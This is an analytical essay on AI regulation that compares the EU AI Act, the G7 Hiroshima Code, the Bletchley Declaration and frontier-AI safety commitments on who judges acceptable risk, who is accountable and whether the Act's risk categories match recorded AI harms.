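The Hiroshima principles and the Bletchley Declaration make no exception for armies. An army's camera that only recognises vehicles would usually fall outside both anyway, because it isn't among the most advanced AI. A frontier model that an army used to choose targets from intercepted messages would fall within both, but neither has a provision on how armies should use it.

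| Case | AI Act | Hiroshima Code | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants, built on another company's model | Applies to all three companies; the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 | Applies to the model's developer if the model is among the most advanced; later principles address the other two | Names employment as an everyday use of AI, with no duties for companies |
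| Unreleased model that finds flaws in cryptography | Disputed; depends on where and how the developer uses it and whether it is heading for the EU market | Applies before release, but is voluntary | Applies as frontier AI, but isn't binding |
| Military system that recognises targets | Doesn't apply if the purpose is exclusively military; may still apply to a general-purpose model inside it | No military exclusion; applies only if the system is among the most advanced | No military exclusion; the frontier agenda applies only if the system is that capable |

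## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and who answers for it?

A provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU even if some risk remains. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce the risks until what is left "is judged to be acceptable". Legislators did not specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable. In practice, the company that wants to sell the system does most of the judging, although standards committees, outside assessors, customers and authorities have some influence.

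### Article 9, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the steps. They would apply, for example, to the company that supplies the telephone system to the doctor's practice, if the system is high-risk because it triages emergency patients.

The supplier first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when practices use the system as intended. These include missed heart attacks and longer waits for callers with certain accents. It then estimates the risks, and must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a manager using the urgency scores to ration home visits. Once practices are using the system, the supplier adds any risks found in the monitoring data.

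The supplier must then act on the risks, first by designing them out as far as is technically feasible, then by adding controls for those it can't eliminate, and finally by giving practices information and, where appropriate, training. For example, sending every mention of chest pain to a person is a design measure. A warning in the manual that the software is less accurate with children's voices is only information, and it isn't enough if the supplier could feasibly have fixed the problem.

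Testing must take place before the sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the supplier has already defined. Suppose the supplier decides that the software may miss at most one emergency in 50, and then plays it recordings of 2,000 real emergencies. The software meets that threshold if it misses no more than 40.

2,000 ÷ 50 = 40

If the software misses 46, it fails, and the supplier can't then relax the limit to one in 40. But Article 9 wouldn't have stopped the supplier from choosing one in 40 at the start, in which case the same software would have passed.

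Finally, the supplier has to judge the residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If ten separate faults each cause one overlooked emergency in 50,000 calls, together they cause about one in 5,000.

### Risks that nobody has to judge

Article 9(3) limits all of this to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Some limit makes sense, since a software company can't do anything about a shortage of ambulances. But this one may also exclude risks that come from the system itself.

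If 300 employers buy the same CV-sorting tool, an applicant it wrongly ranks low may not get an interview with any of them. The provider can make such errors rarer, but when one occurs, no redesign or manual will stop all 300 employers from making the same mistake about the same person. On a strict reading of the EU AI Act, the provider can leave that risk out of its assessment because it is hard to reduce. Nobody then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, even though difficulty is a poor reason to ignore it.

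### Does cost count?

The Commission's 2021 proposal looked stricter. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, explain that the proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from EU law on medical devices. The Commission had insisted that device makers apply this requirement without considering cost. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they didn't know when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document.

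Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Article 9 contains neither "as far as possible" nor "reasonably judged", so lawyers now disagree about how much a provider has to spend.

Suppose the supplier's customers handle five million calls a year, and one in 50,000 is an overlooked emergency, which makes 100 a year. A better speech model would cost €2 million a year and prevent 50 of them, at €40,000 each. A second model that checks every call would cost another €10 million and prevent ten more, at €1 million each. Assume preventing one overlooked emergency is worth €200,000.

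The supplier should buy the better speech model under any reading of Article 9, but whether it must buy the checking model depends on the reading. If a measure only has to be "technically feasible" to be required, the supplier has to buy it. If costs are weighed against benefits, it doesn't have to, because the cost is five times the benefit. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 as a version of the "reasonably practicable" test from British safety law, under which a company must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. It is unclear whether a cost of five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

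It is also unclear whether the Act allows a very useful system to carry more risk than a trivial one. EU law on medical devices requires weighing a device's risks against its benefits, but Article 9 doesn't mention benefits. Teichmann points out that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Existing law sets a minimum, since any bias that remains can hardly count as acceptable if it amounts to unlawful discrimination, but a lot of unfairness is lawful.

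### One harmonised standard so far

Technical standards were supposed to supply much of the missing detail. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. The two bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

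By October 2026 one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready and the rest were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, which Article 17 of the Act requires (BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026)). A company that follows the standard will be better organised, but the standard doesn't set a limit on how often a telephone system may miss a heart attack.

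The standard on risk management won't settle that either in its present form. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but only as guidance. The draft may still change, since Germany's standards body was taking public comments on it until 11 November (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

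So the committee has mostly left the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. Written criteria are still useful, because an authority can compare them with what the provider did. They don't help much if the provider chose lenient criteria and followed them.

### Assessors, deployers and authorities

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers need an outside assessor unless they follow harmonised standards, most of which don't exist yet. AI inside regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law requires, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the assessors under those laws check the AI Act's requirements too.

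An assessor can find that the supplier tested the telephone system badly or ignored its own criteria, but the assessor has no official figure for rejecting one missed emergency in 50 as too many. Its best argument would probably be a comparison with rival systems. If they miss one in 200, the supplier would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as was technically feasible.

Article 27 requires some deployers to make their own assessment of the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A doctor's practice that treats public patients would probably have to do this, but the hotel chain in Vienna that uses AI to hire cleaners would not.

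The practice would describe how and how often it will use the system, which callers the system could harm and how, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. It would then report the results to the national market surveillance authority. Under the Digital Omnibus, the practice can reuse relevant parts of the assessment that data protection law requires, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire.

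The practice knows things that the supplier doesn't, such as whether it still has a nurse. If it has let the nurse go, overlooked emergencies rise from one in 50,000 calls to one in 5,000, and the supplier's judgement of the residual risk no longer holds. But Article 27 only requires the practice to describe the risks and its plans for them. It doesn't have to conclude that the risks are acceptable, so it could list a serious one and carry on using the system.

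Authorities can overrule these private judgements, but only after a system is on the market and someone has noticed a danger. Article 82 lets them order changes to a high-risk system, or its withdrawal, if it endangers people even though it meets the Act's requirements.

### Risk tiers for the most capable models

The EU Code of Practice is more demanding about how a company reaches its decision. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the rules for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign must define risk tiers for each of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the company's model has reached. For other systemic risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

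Suppose a developer gives 100 novices a difficult laboratory task and decides that a model enters the unacceptable tier, unless it has strong safeguards, once 40 of them can succeed with its help. In the test, 30 succeed. That looks comfortable, but the code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for errors in the test, for later improvements in the model and for users who get round the safeguards. If success rates for earlier models rose by a third after release, as people learned to use them better, the developer should expect

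30 × 4/3 = 40

and the model is already at the limit.

If a signatory finds the systemic risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead, and it may have to restrict or recall the model. When it releases a model, it must send the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

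AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement that companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, when they might otherwise use their discretion close to a launch. This is an improvement for the same reason that it helps to fix a test threshold beforehand under Article 9. But the company still chooses the tier. A competitor could set its limit at 60 novices out of 100 and also comply with the code if it could justify the figure to the AI Office.

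The estimates don't have to be numerical either, as the code accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers developers sample wording that defines one unacceptable tier as a model being able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. People could reasonably disagree about whether a particular attack was sophisticated enough to count.

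### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the code divides the work among four roles. A company is presumed to have met this part of the commitment if it follows the arrangement below in a way that suits the risks of its models.

| Role | Who holds it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Oversees how the company manages systemic risk |
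| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Supports and checks the risk owners, and conducts risk assessments |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the board whether the whole process is adequate |

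Responsibility is divided because a head of product who has promised customers a launch in May is badly placed to decide alone whether the model will be safe by then. The code requires oversight by someone without that conflict. Companies must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One of the code's examples is not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

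However, the code doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. If the head of product and the chief risk officer disagree, the company decides how to settle it and describes the decision in its report to the AI Office. A study that the European Commission published in October 2026 focuses on the four roles because it found that they most needed clarification. It notes that the roles reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

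### The thresholds that companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, already had developers set their own limits. The companies promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

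Many of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish such a framework did so, though not all. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

The published thresholds are also hard to compare. In its 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of several catastrophic scenarios if the company couldn't reduce the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework instead used a test score, allowing deployment only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons.

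xAI's number is easier to check than Meta's description, but it isn't obviously safer. Suppose a model answers exactly one such question in 20, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 times has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that is intolerable depends on how useful the answer is, which the score doesn't measure.

The companies had also agreed in Seoul that thresholds should be set with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". The EU code requires a company only to describe whether and how such input affects its decisions.

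### Has the EU handed a political choice to companies?

Critics of this arrangement argue that how much danger the public should bear is a political question, which companies and technical committees have no mandate to answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino say that judgements about acceptable risk unavoidably depend on values, and want regulators and the people affected to have a say in them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't find out who the experts work for.

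In its reply, the European Commission said that seven of its officials observe the committee and that it reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard afterwards. But the Commission also called standardisation a private, "market driven" activity and said it can't interfere in the technical content as long as a standard fits the law. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

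These checks can stop a committee from contradicting the Act. They do much less to control the level of acceptable risk, because the draft standard lets each provider set it. The Commission could properly approve the standard even if no public official had considered how many missed heart attacks are acceptable.

Defenders reply that no legislator could fix numbers for so many uses, and they have a point. Suppose the Act allowed face recognition to match the wrong person once in every 1,000 scans. At an airport gate, a mistake might mean a guard checks a passport. If the police scanned a crowd of 100,000, the same error rate would flag 100 innocent people. Annex III also covers exams, loans, asylum and the water supply, and a limit that suited one of these in 2024 could be out of date by 2027.

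### How aviation and nuclear safety set limits

Aviation and nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem, and their experience supports part of each argument.

Under European rules for large aeroplanes, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind:

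1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 was a guess, but anyone could see it and dispute it, and the same limit applied to every manufacturer.

Britain settled its nuclear limits more publicly. After a long inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the Health and Safety Executive published its view of tolerable risk in 1988, invited comments and revised it in 1992. It set the limit for someone living near a large industrial plant at a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year. Below one in a million, it would not normally ask for further reductions. Between those levels, the operator had to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

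The defenders are right that legislators don't usually choose such numbers. Public regulators set them, instead of leaving manufacturers and plant operators to do so alone, and gave reasons that other people could challenge. The same approach could work for AI with a narrow use and measurable results. For example, a health authority could set a maximum rate of missed emergencies for telephone triage. The approach would work badly for software that helps to decide asylum claims, where officials may not agree on what a correct answer is.

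The argument about too many uses is much weaker for the most capable models, because the code names four risks and the chairs of its safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. A regulator could discuss a common limit with every one of them. The main obstacle is the lack of an accident record, since nobody can count how often a model has helped a novice to start an epidemic. The AI Office could still set a shared limit on capability, such as a maximum number of novices who succeed at a laboratory task. It might choose the wrong number, but so might each company, and a common limit would at least stop a developer from gaining an advantage by choosing a lax one.

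Even a good limit on risk works only if the risk is assessed honestly. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, Boeing had rated a failure of its new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so it didn't apply the one-in-a-billion limit to that failure. American regulators had left much of the safety assessment to the company.

### Who answers when the judgement is wrong

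The instruments differ more in their consequences than in the risks they name.

| Instrument | Who answers, and to whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Fines; orders to correct, withdraw or recall a system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers, to the AI Office | Fines; orders to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model |
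| Seoul commitments | Companies, to the public | Criticism |
| Hiroshima Code | Organisations that choose to report, to anyone who reads the reports | Criticism |
| Bletchley Declaration | Developers, whom governments encourage to be accountable | Nothing specified |

A provider that breaks Article 9 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum for giving authorities false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million for breaching Article 9, and one with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. National authorities can't impose these fines for Annex III systems until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

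The fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 is easier to ignore. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not for skipping the assessment, so that penalty depends on national law. Each country also decides how far to fine its own public authorities, which make up many of the deployers that must do the assessment.

None of these fines goes to the person who was hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation for harm caused by software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient whose heart attack the telephone system missed could claim from the supplier without proving negligence, though she would have to show that the software was defective and caused her injury. A caller who waited longer because of her accent, but wasn't injured, couldn't use the directive. She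 could complain to the market surveillance authority, which can act against the supplier but can't award her compensation.

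## Do the risk categories match the harm AI does?

Duties and fines under the AI Act depend on the category of a system or model. If a dangerous system is placed in the minimal tier, nobody has to judge its residual risk. Classifying a system too strictly makes a company test and document a tool that could hardly hurt anyone.

Nobody seems to have measured how often either mistake happens. The high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so it is too early to see whether they reduce harm. Researchers have instead studied how people classify systems, which AI incidents reach the news, and which risks laws and codes discuss.

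### Can companies classify their own systems?

In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk one, and couldn't classify the other 40%, so the share of high-risk systems in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, all at Siemens, studied how employees apply the Act as originally adopted. They built a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions, and 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used it. Eleven classified a system from their own work while at least two members of the research team watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the tool recorded how long they spent on each question and which explanations they opened.

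The employees had trouble with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, but clear explanations and examples helped. The systems in the first group were mostly ordinary industrial ones, such as software that plans how to take apart electric car batteries. Another system estimates the voltage in local electricity grids from measurements at substations. Annex III covers safety components in the electricity supply, so this system's tier could depend on whether it helps to prevent accidents or only to plan repairs. An engineer may know which it does without realising that the answer could affect the system's tier.

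The study took place at a single large company with legal experts to check the tool, and a small firm would probably find it harder to classify its systems. The study also can't show whether the tiers are the right ones, since an employee can classify a system correctly even if the list is poorly designed.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test for AI, in which an AI system reads a short description of a product, including its field, input data and intended use, and picks one of four risk tiers. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases the AI finds with the share of its labels that are correct, was 0.87 for banned systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. If there were 100 banned systems, a score of 0.87 could mean that the AI found 87 and wrongly labelled 13 others as banned.

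Limited-risk systems (those subject to transparency duties) were harder to tell from minimal-risk ones, and the choice of keywords could change the answer. The paper attributes this to unclear definitions in the Act, but some of the confusion may come from the benchmark's label. The duties in Article 50 depend on features such as whether a system interacts with people or generates content, while the benchmark describes limited-risk systems as ones that work in or near critical fields.

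### Which incidents reach the news

*RiskNet* (2026) is a large dataset of AI incidents taken from news reports. The six most common types of incident make up about 76% of the dataset. No study appears to have sorted recorded incidents into the Act's tiers, so the last column below is only a rough comparison.

| Type of incident | Share | Main rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.78% | Accuracy and robustness duties, for high-risk systems only |
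| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.16% | Duties for models with systemic risk |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.75% | Ban on harmful manipulation; some transparency duties |
| False or misleading information | 11.08% | Some transparency duties |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 9.09% | Cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems and models with systemic risk |
| Loss of privacy | 5.92% | Mostly left to data protection law |

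The second and third rows are the hardest to fit into the tiers.

18.16% + 11.75% = 29.91%

In many of these cases, a criminal presumably decided how to use the system. The Act classifies most systems by the purpose their provider intends, and ordinary providers do not intend their writing assistants to be used for fraud. A writing assistant therefore does not become high-risk because criminals use it for scams. If it runs on one of the most capable models, that model's developer has to look for systemic risks, but criminals can clone voices with much weaker models.

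Incident counts are poor evidence of how much harm each kind of AI does, though. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias in the public collections that researchers commonly use, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Newspapers will cover a fraud in which someone uses a cloned voice to persuade a bank to transfer €20 million. They are less likely to hear about a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects 10,000 people, because each person gets an ordinary rejection email and has no reason to contact a journalist.

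In the areas that Annex III covers, such as hiring, credit and asylum, victims often can't see the error, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that those areas don't belong on the list. The shares also give an incident that hurt one person the same weight as one that hurt a million. Nobody can turn them into probabilities without knowing how often people use each kind of system safely.

### Which risks governance documents discuss

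*RiskNet* uses category names that match those in a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The AI risk repository* (2024). The repository draws on 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from 74 documents. Its taxonomy has 24 narrower types of risk, which makes it possible to compare the risks governments write about with what goes wrong.

The documents come from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and similar texts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a document scores 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it covers the risk in a few sentences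 at most, and 3 if it covers the risk clearly and specifically over several sentences.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents most often covered security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, risks from several interacting AI agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power and environmental harm. The Hiroshima Code, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act have similar gaps, as they barely mention or omit job losses and concentration of power.

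Three of the six most frequent incident types in *RiskNet* are also among the five most covered risks: security weaknesses, lack of robustness and loss of privacy. The other three incident types are cyberattacks and weapons, fraud, and false information.

18.16% + 11.75% + 11.08% = 40.99%

These three types make up about 41% of the recorded incidents, and none of them is in the top five for coverage. Rarer types may add to that share. Lawmakers may have had good reason to write less about fraud in AI laws, since fraud was a crime long before AI.

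The comparison is rough. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law. The language model tends to overstate coverage, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* warns against relying on the result for governance failure because the model misapplied the category. It also reports that a systematic validation study was still under way when the project analysed a March 2026 snapshot. Length is also a poor guide to strength, since one sentence banning a practice can have more effect than ten pages of recommendations.

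*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online essay, tries to correct for this by giving the top score only to rules with enforcement. It scores 21 instruments, including the AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64. When the risks were grouped into eight areas, 58% of the scores were 0 and 2% were 3. The Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, while Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3 on both.

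An average over 29 risks penalises any instrument with a narrow purpose. A treaty that completely banned one of them, with inspectors and penalties, would score

3 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.10

and look almost worthless. The figures for particular areas are more useful than the average, but they are one person's judgement.

### Malicious uses

*Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, examines how far the Act covers each of nine ways to cause harm deliberately with AI.

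| Coverage, in Elcano's judgement | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |
| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud and scams; cyberattacks |
| None, or only incidental | Biological and chemical weapons; AI that someone sets loose with destructive goals; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |

EU lawmakers left many of these gaps deliberately. Making a nerve agent or stealing from someone's bank account is illegal with or without AI, and they didn't want to regulate the same thing twice. Elcano accepts that reasoning within Europe. Its main concern is that the gaps weaken the Act's influence as a model for other countries, which are unlikely to adopt all the European laws that help to fill them. It also argues that AI makes these crimes easier and more tempting, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer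 people.

Elcano's verdict on weapons is too harsh. The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but Elcano counts the duties for models with systemic risk as only generic. Its verdict on fake content is partly out of date, because it was written before the 2026 amendments banned AI tools for making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

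Elcano also suggests that the Commission could add persuasive AI to Annex III without a new law. That could work for a chatbot designed to influence voters, since democratic processes are one of the annex's eight areas, but not for most companion apps, which fall outside all eight.

### Ebers's case against the Act's categories

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that the Act isn't really risk-based. A regulator could aim to remove all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or to balance the reduction against the cost. Ebers thinks the Act aims to do the last of these, but concludes that it lacks the means because it doesn't weigh benefits.

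The example is medical. Some AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are more accurate than transparent ones. Suppose an opaque triage system misses one emergency in 200 and a transparent one misses one in 50. Over 10,000 emergencies, the difference is

10,000/50 − 10,000/200 = 150

missed emergencies. Under EU law on medical devices, a manufacturer can argue that such a benefit outweighs the opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument, although both laws can apply to one device.

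This goes too far as a description of the whole Act. Article 7 tells the Commission to consider benefits when it changes Annex III. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that benefits are also weighed in the bans, for example in the exception that allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons.

On one reading, EU lawmakers first weighed the possible harm from a kind of system against its purpose, then weighed the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. They left minimal-risk systems alone because the burden of rules would have outweighed their benefit. But they did this weighing for whole categories. The supplier of an individual triage system still has to apply Article 9, which doesn't mention benefits.

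Ebers makes a stronger case about evidence. The Commission admitted in 2021 that solid evidence of harm from AI was "scarce". It relied heavily on a public consultation that used closed questions with suggested answers. In some areas, its proposal departed from what most respondents wanted. Parliament and the member states then added bans and high-risk areas with little or no explanation, and Ebers calls the result "largely arbitrary".

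Lawmakers couldn't simply have waited for better data, because some harms may never appear in any dataset, such as an asylum seeker being sent home because of faulty software. But lawmakers could have explained how they chose the eight areas. Article 7 has criteria for adding uses to the list, and according to Ebers, no official document shows how anyone applied those criteria to the original list.

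Ebers also objects that the lists are closed. A tool that only finds duplicate applications can fall under Annex III, and its provider then has to show that it is exempt. A robot that chats with care home residents may escape the high-risk tier because it isn't a medical device, even if it affects their mental health. Article 9 requires risk management only for systems already in the high-risk tier, so the robot's maker has no duty under that article to carry out the assessment that might reveal the danger.

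### Certainty and amendment

Ebers gives too little weight to the advantages of a fixed list. A company can look up its duties before it pays for a study of the risks, and an authority can check that conclusion against the company's instructions and advertising. The list also makes it harder for providers to reach a lower risk tier through optimistic estimates, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

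Lawmakers can also correct a list, as they did when they banned the intimate-image tools about eight months after the Commission proposed the amending law. Ebers agrees that the Act's faults can be fixed through guidelines, standards, codes of practice and changes to Annex III.

The 40% of systems that appliedAI couldn't classify suggest that the categories provide less certainty than they appear to. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that EU law also sorts medical devices into classes, but with decades of practice behind it. The AI Act may become equally predictable with time. Frequent amendments would delay that, so lawmakers have to choose between keeping the list familiar to companies and updating it as the technology changes.

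### Can anyone grade a violation of rights?

Ebers wants more weighing of costs and benefits, but other critics think the Act already treats rights too much like product safety. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung trace the problem to 2019, when a 52-member expert group advised the Commission to regulate AI by risk and to add a precautionary approach where the threat was substantial or unacceptable. Yeung was a member of the group, and Smuha coordinated it.

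In its 2020 plans for a law, the Commission ignored the advice about precaution and proposed to regulate AI much like toys and measuring instruments. Smuha and Yeung object that AI is part of a larger arrangement of people and institutions. For example, software that flags benefit fraud is used in an office with targets, tired staff and an appeals process, and a test of the software alone leaves all of that out. They also argue that the final Act leaves many key tasks to providers, without enough oversight or ways for people to get redress.

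Yeung and Lee Bygrave had already objected to ranking rights violations from trivial to serious, in a work that Ebers quotes. Ebers adds that risk analysis usually looks at the average person, so a terrible loss for a few people can be overlooked. This is hard to reconcile with Ebers's call to weigh benefits more, which would cause more of those losses to be overlooked.

Suppose the fraud software handles a million claimants a year and falsely accuses one in 100,000. Ten innocent people lose their income. The agency could describe the risk to each claimant as 0.001%. It could also give the chance that the software falsely accuses at least one person in a year, which, if the errors are independent, is

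1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

or almost certain. Both figures are correct. Gasiola and colleagues discuss this ambiguity, and warn that providers who choose their own method could use it to put a system in too low a category. They favour looking at severity first, which should make it harder to average away the ten people.

The usual reply to the critics is that courts routinely weigh rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if those limits are provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no balancing. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls. The court accepted that fighting serious crime justified storing some data, but found that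 the directive went further than strictly necessary.

So rights can sometimes be weighed against other interests, but a court's test is very different from a provider's estimate. A judge hears both sides, considers whether a milder measure would work, and gives reasons in public. A judge also wouldn't excuse a false accusation because the agency had treated 99,999 other claimants fairly.

Any scheme with a million claimants will wrong somebody, even if people make all the decisions, so regulators have to consider likelihood when choosing which schemes to inspect first. Using probability this way is compatible with rights, as long as it isn't also used to decide that ten wronged claimants need no remedy. The Act's tiers mostly set priorities. The Act gives the ten claimants little beyond a right to complain to an authority and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation.

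### What the 2026 amendments left alone

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raposo argues that the Digital Omnibus mostly gave companies more time to comply. A company that can't comply because a technical standard doesn't exist may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. Raposo also doubts that one set of standards can suit hospitals, police forces and schools, or that enough assessors are qualified under several laws at once.

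Raposo is equally doubtful about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus created one at EU level and gave countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open their own. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines but still liable for any harm it causes. Raposo expects few companies to volunteer.

These are good objections to the system around the high-risk tier, but they would be just as strong if Annex III listed exactly the right uses. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the Commission's original proposal did not change the categories. The final law did change some boundaries, by narrowing the definition of a safety component and adding the two bans. Raposo praises the ban on intimate-image tools as "a good rule" that closes a real gap. The care-home robot's position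 is unchanged.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* also criticises the same law, but as deregulation that delayed safeguards before they took effect. AlgorithmWatch and Raposo disagree about whether the Act was too strict, but both think the EU should have put more work into finishing the standards.

### Texts without tiers

The Hiroshima Code and the Bletchley Declaration have no risk tiers, so a system cannot be put in the wrong one, and Ebers's complaint about closed lists hardly applies. The G7 call the Code's actions a "non-exhaustive list" and the Code a "living document". However, both texts concentrate on the most advanced AI, and that boundary can be as arbitrary as a list. For example, a simple care-home robot falls outside it no matter how much harm it does.

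The complaint about evidence applies at least as strongly to the Code as to the Act. The G7 took much of its list of dangers from promises companies had made a few months earlier, and cited no record of incidents. Fraud, which accounts for much of the 12% in *RiskNet*'s third category, appears in the Code only under the general heading "criminal misuse". The governments at Bletchley handled the lack of evidence better, because they admitted they didn't fully understand frontier models and agreed to support research on them.

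The G7 Code of Conduct mentions benefits more readily than the EU AI Act does, for example by noting that hacking skills can help defenders. But it gives no method for weighing a benefit against a risk. A developer choosing between a stricter filter and a more useful chemistry assistant gets no more help from the Code than from Article 9 of the Act.

Under the G7 Code, states "must abide by" their obligations under human rights law, and organisations should respect human rights, whatever the level of risk. This approach is close to what critics of grading want. But the G7 also ask for actions "commensurate to the risks" and describe only "substantial" risks to human rights as unacceptable, so a developer could decide that a small risk is tolerable. The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights without grading them or giving anyone a way to enforce them.

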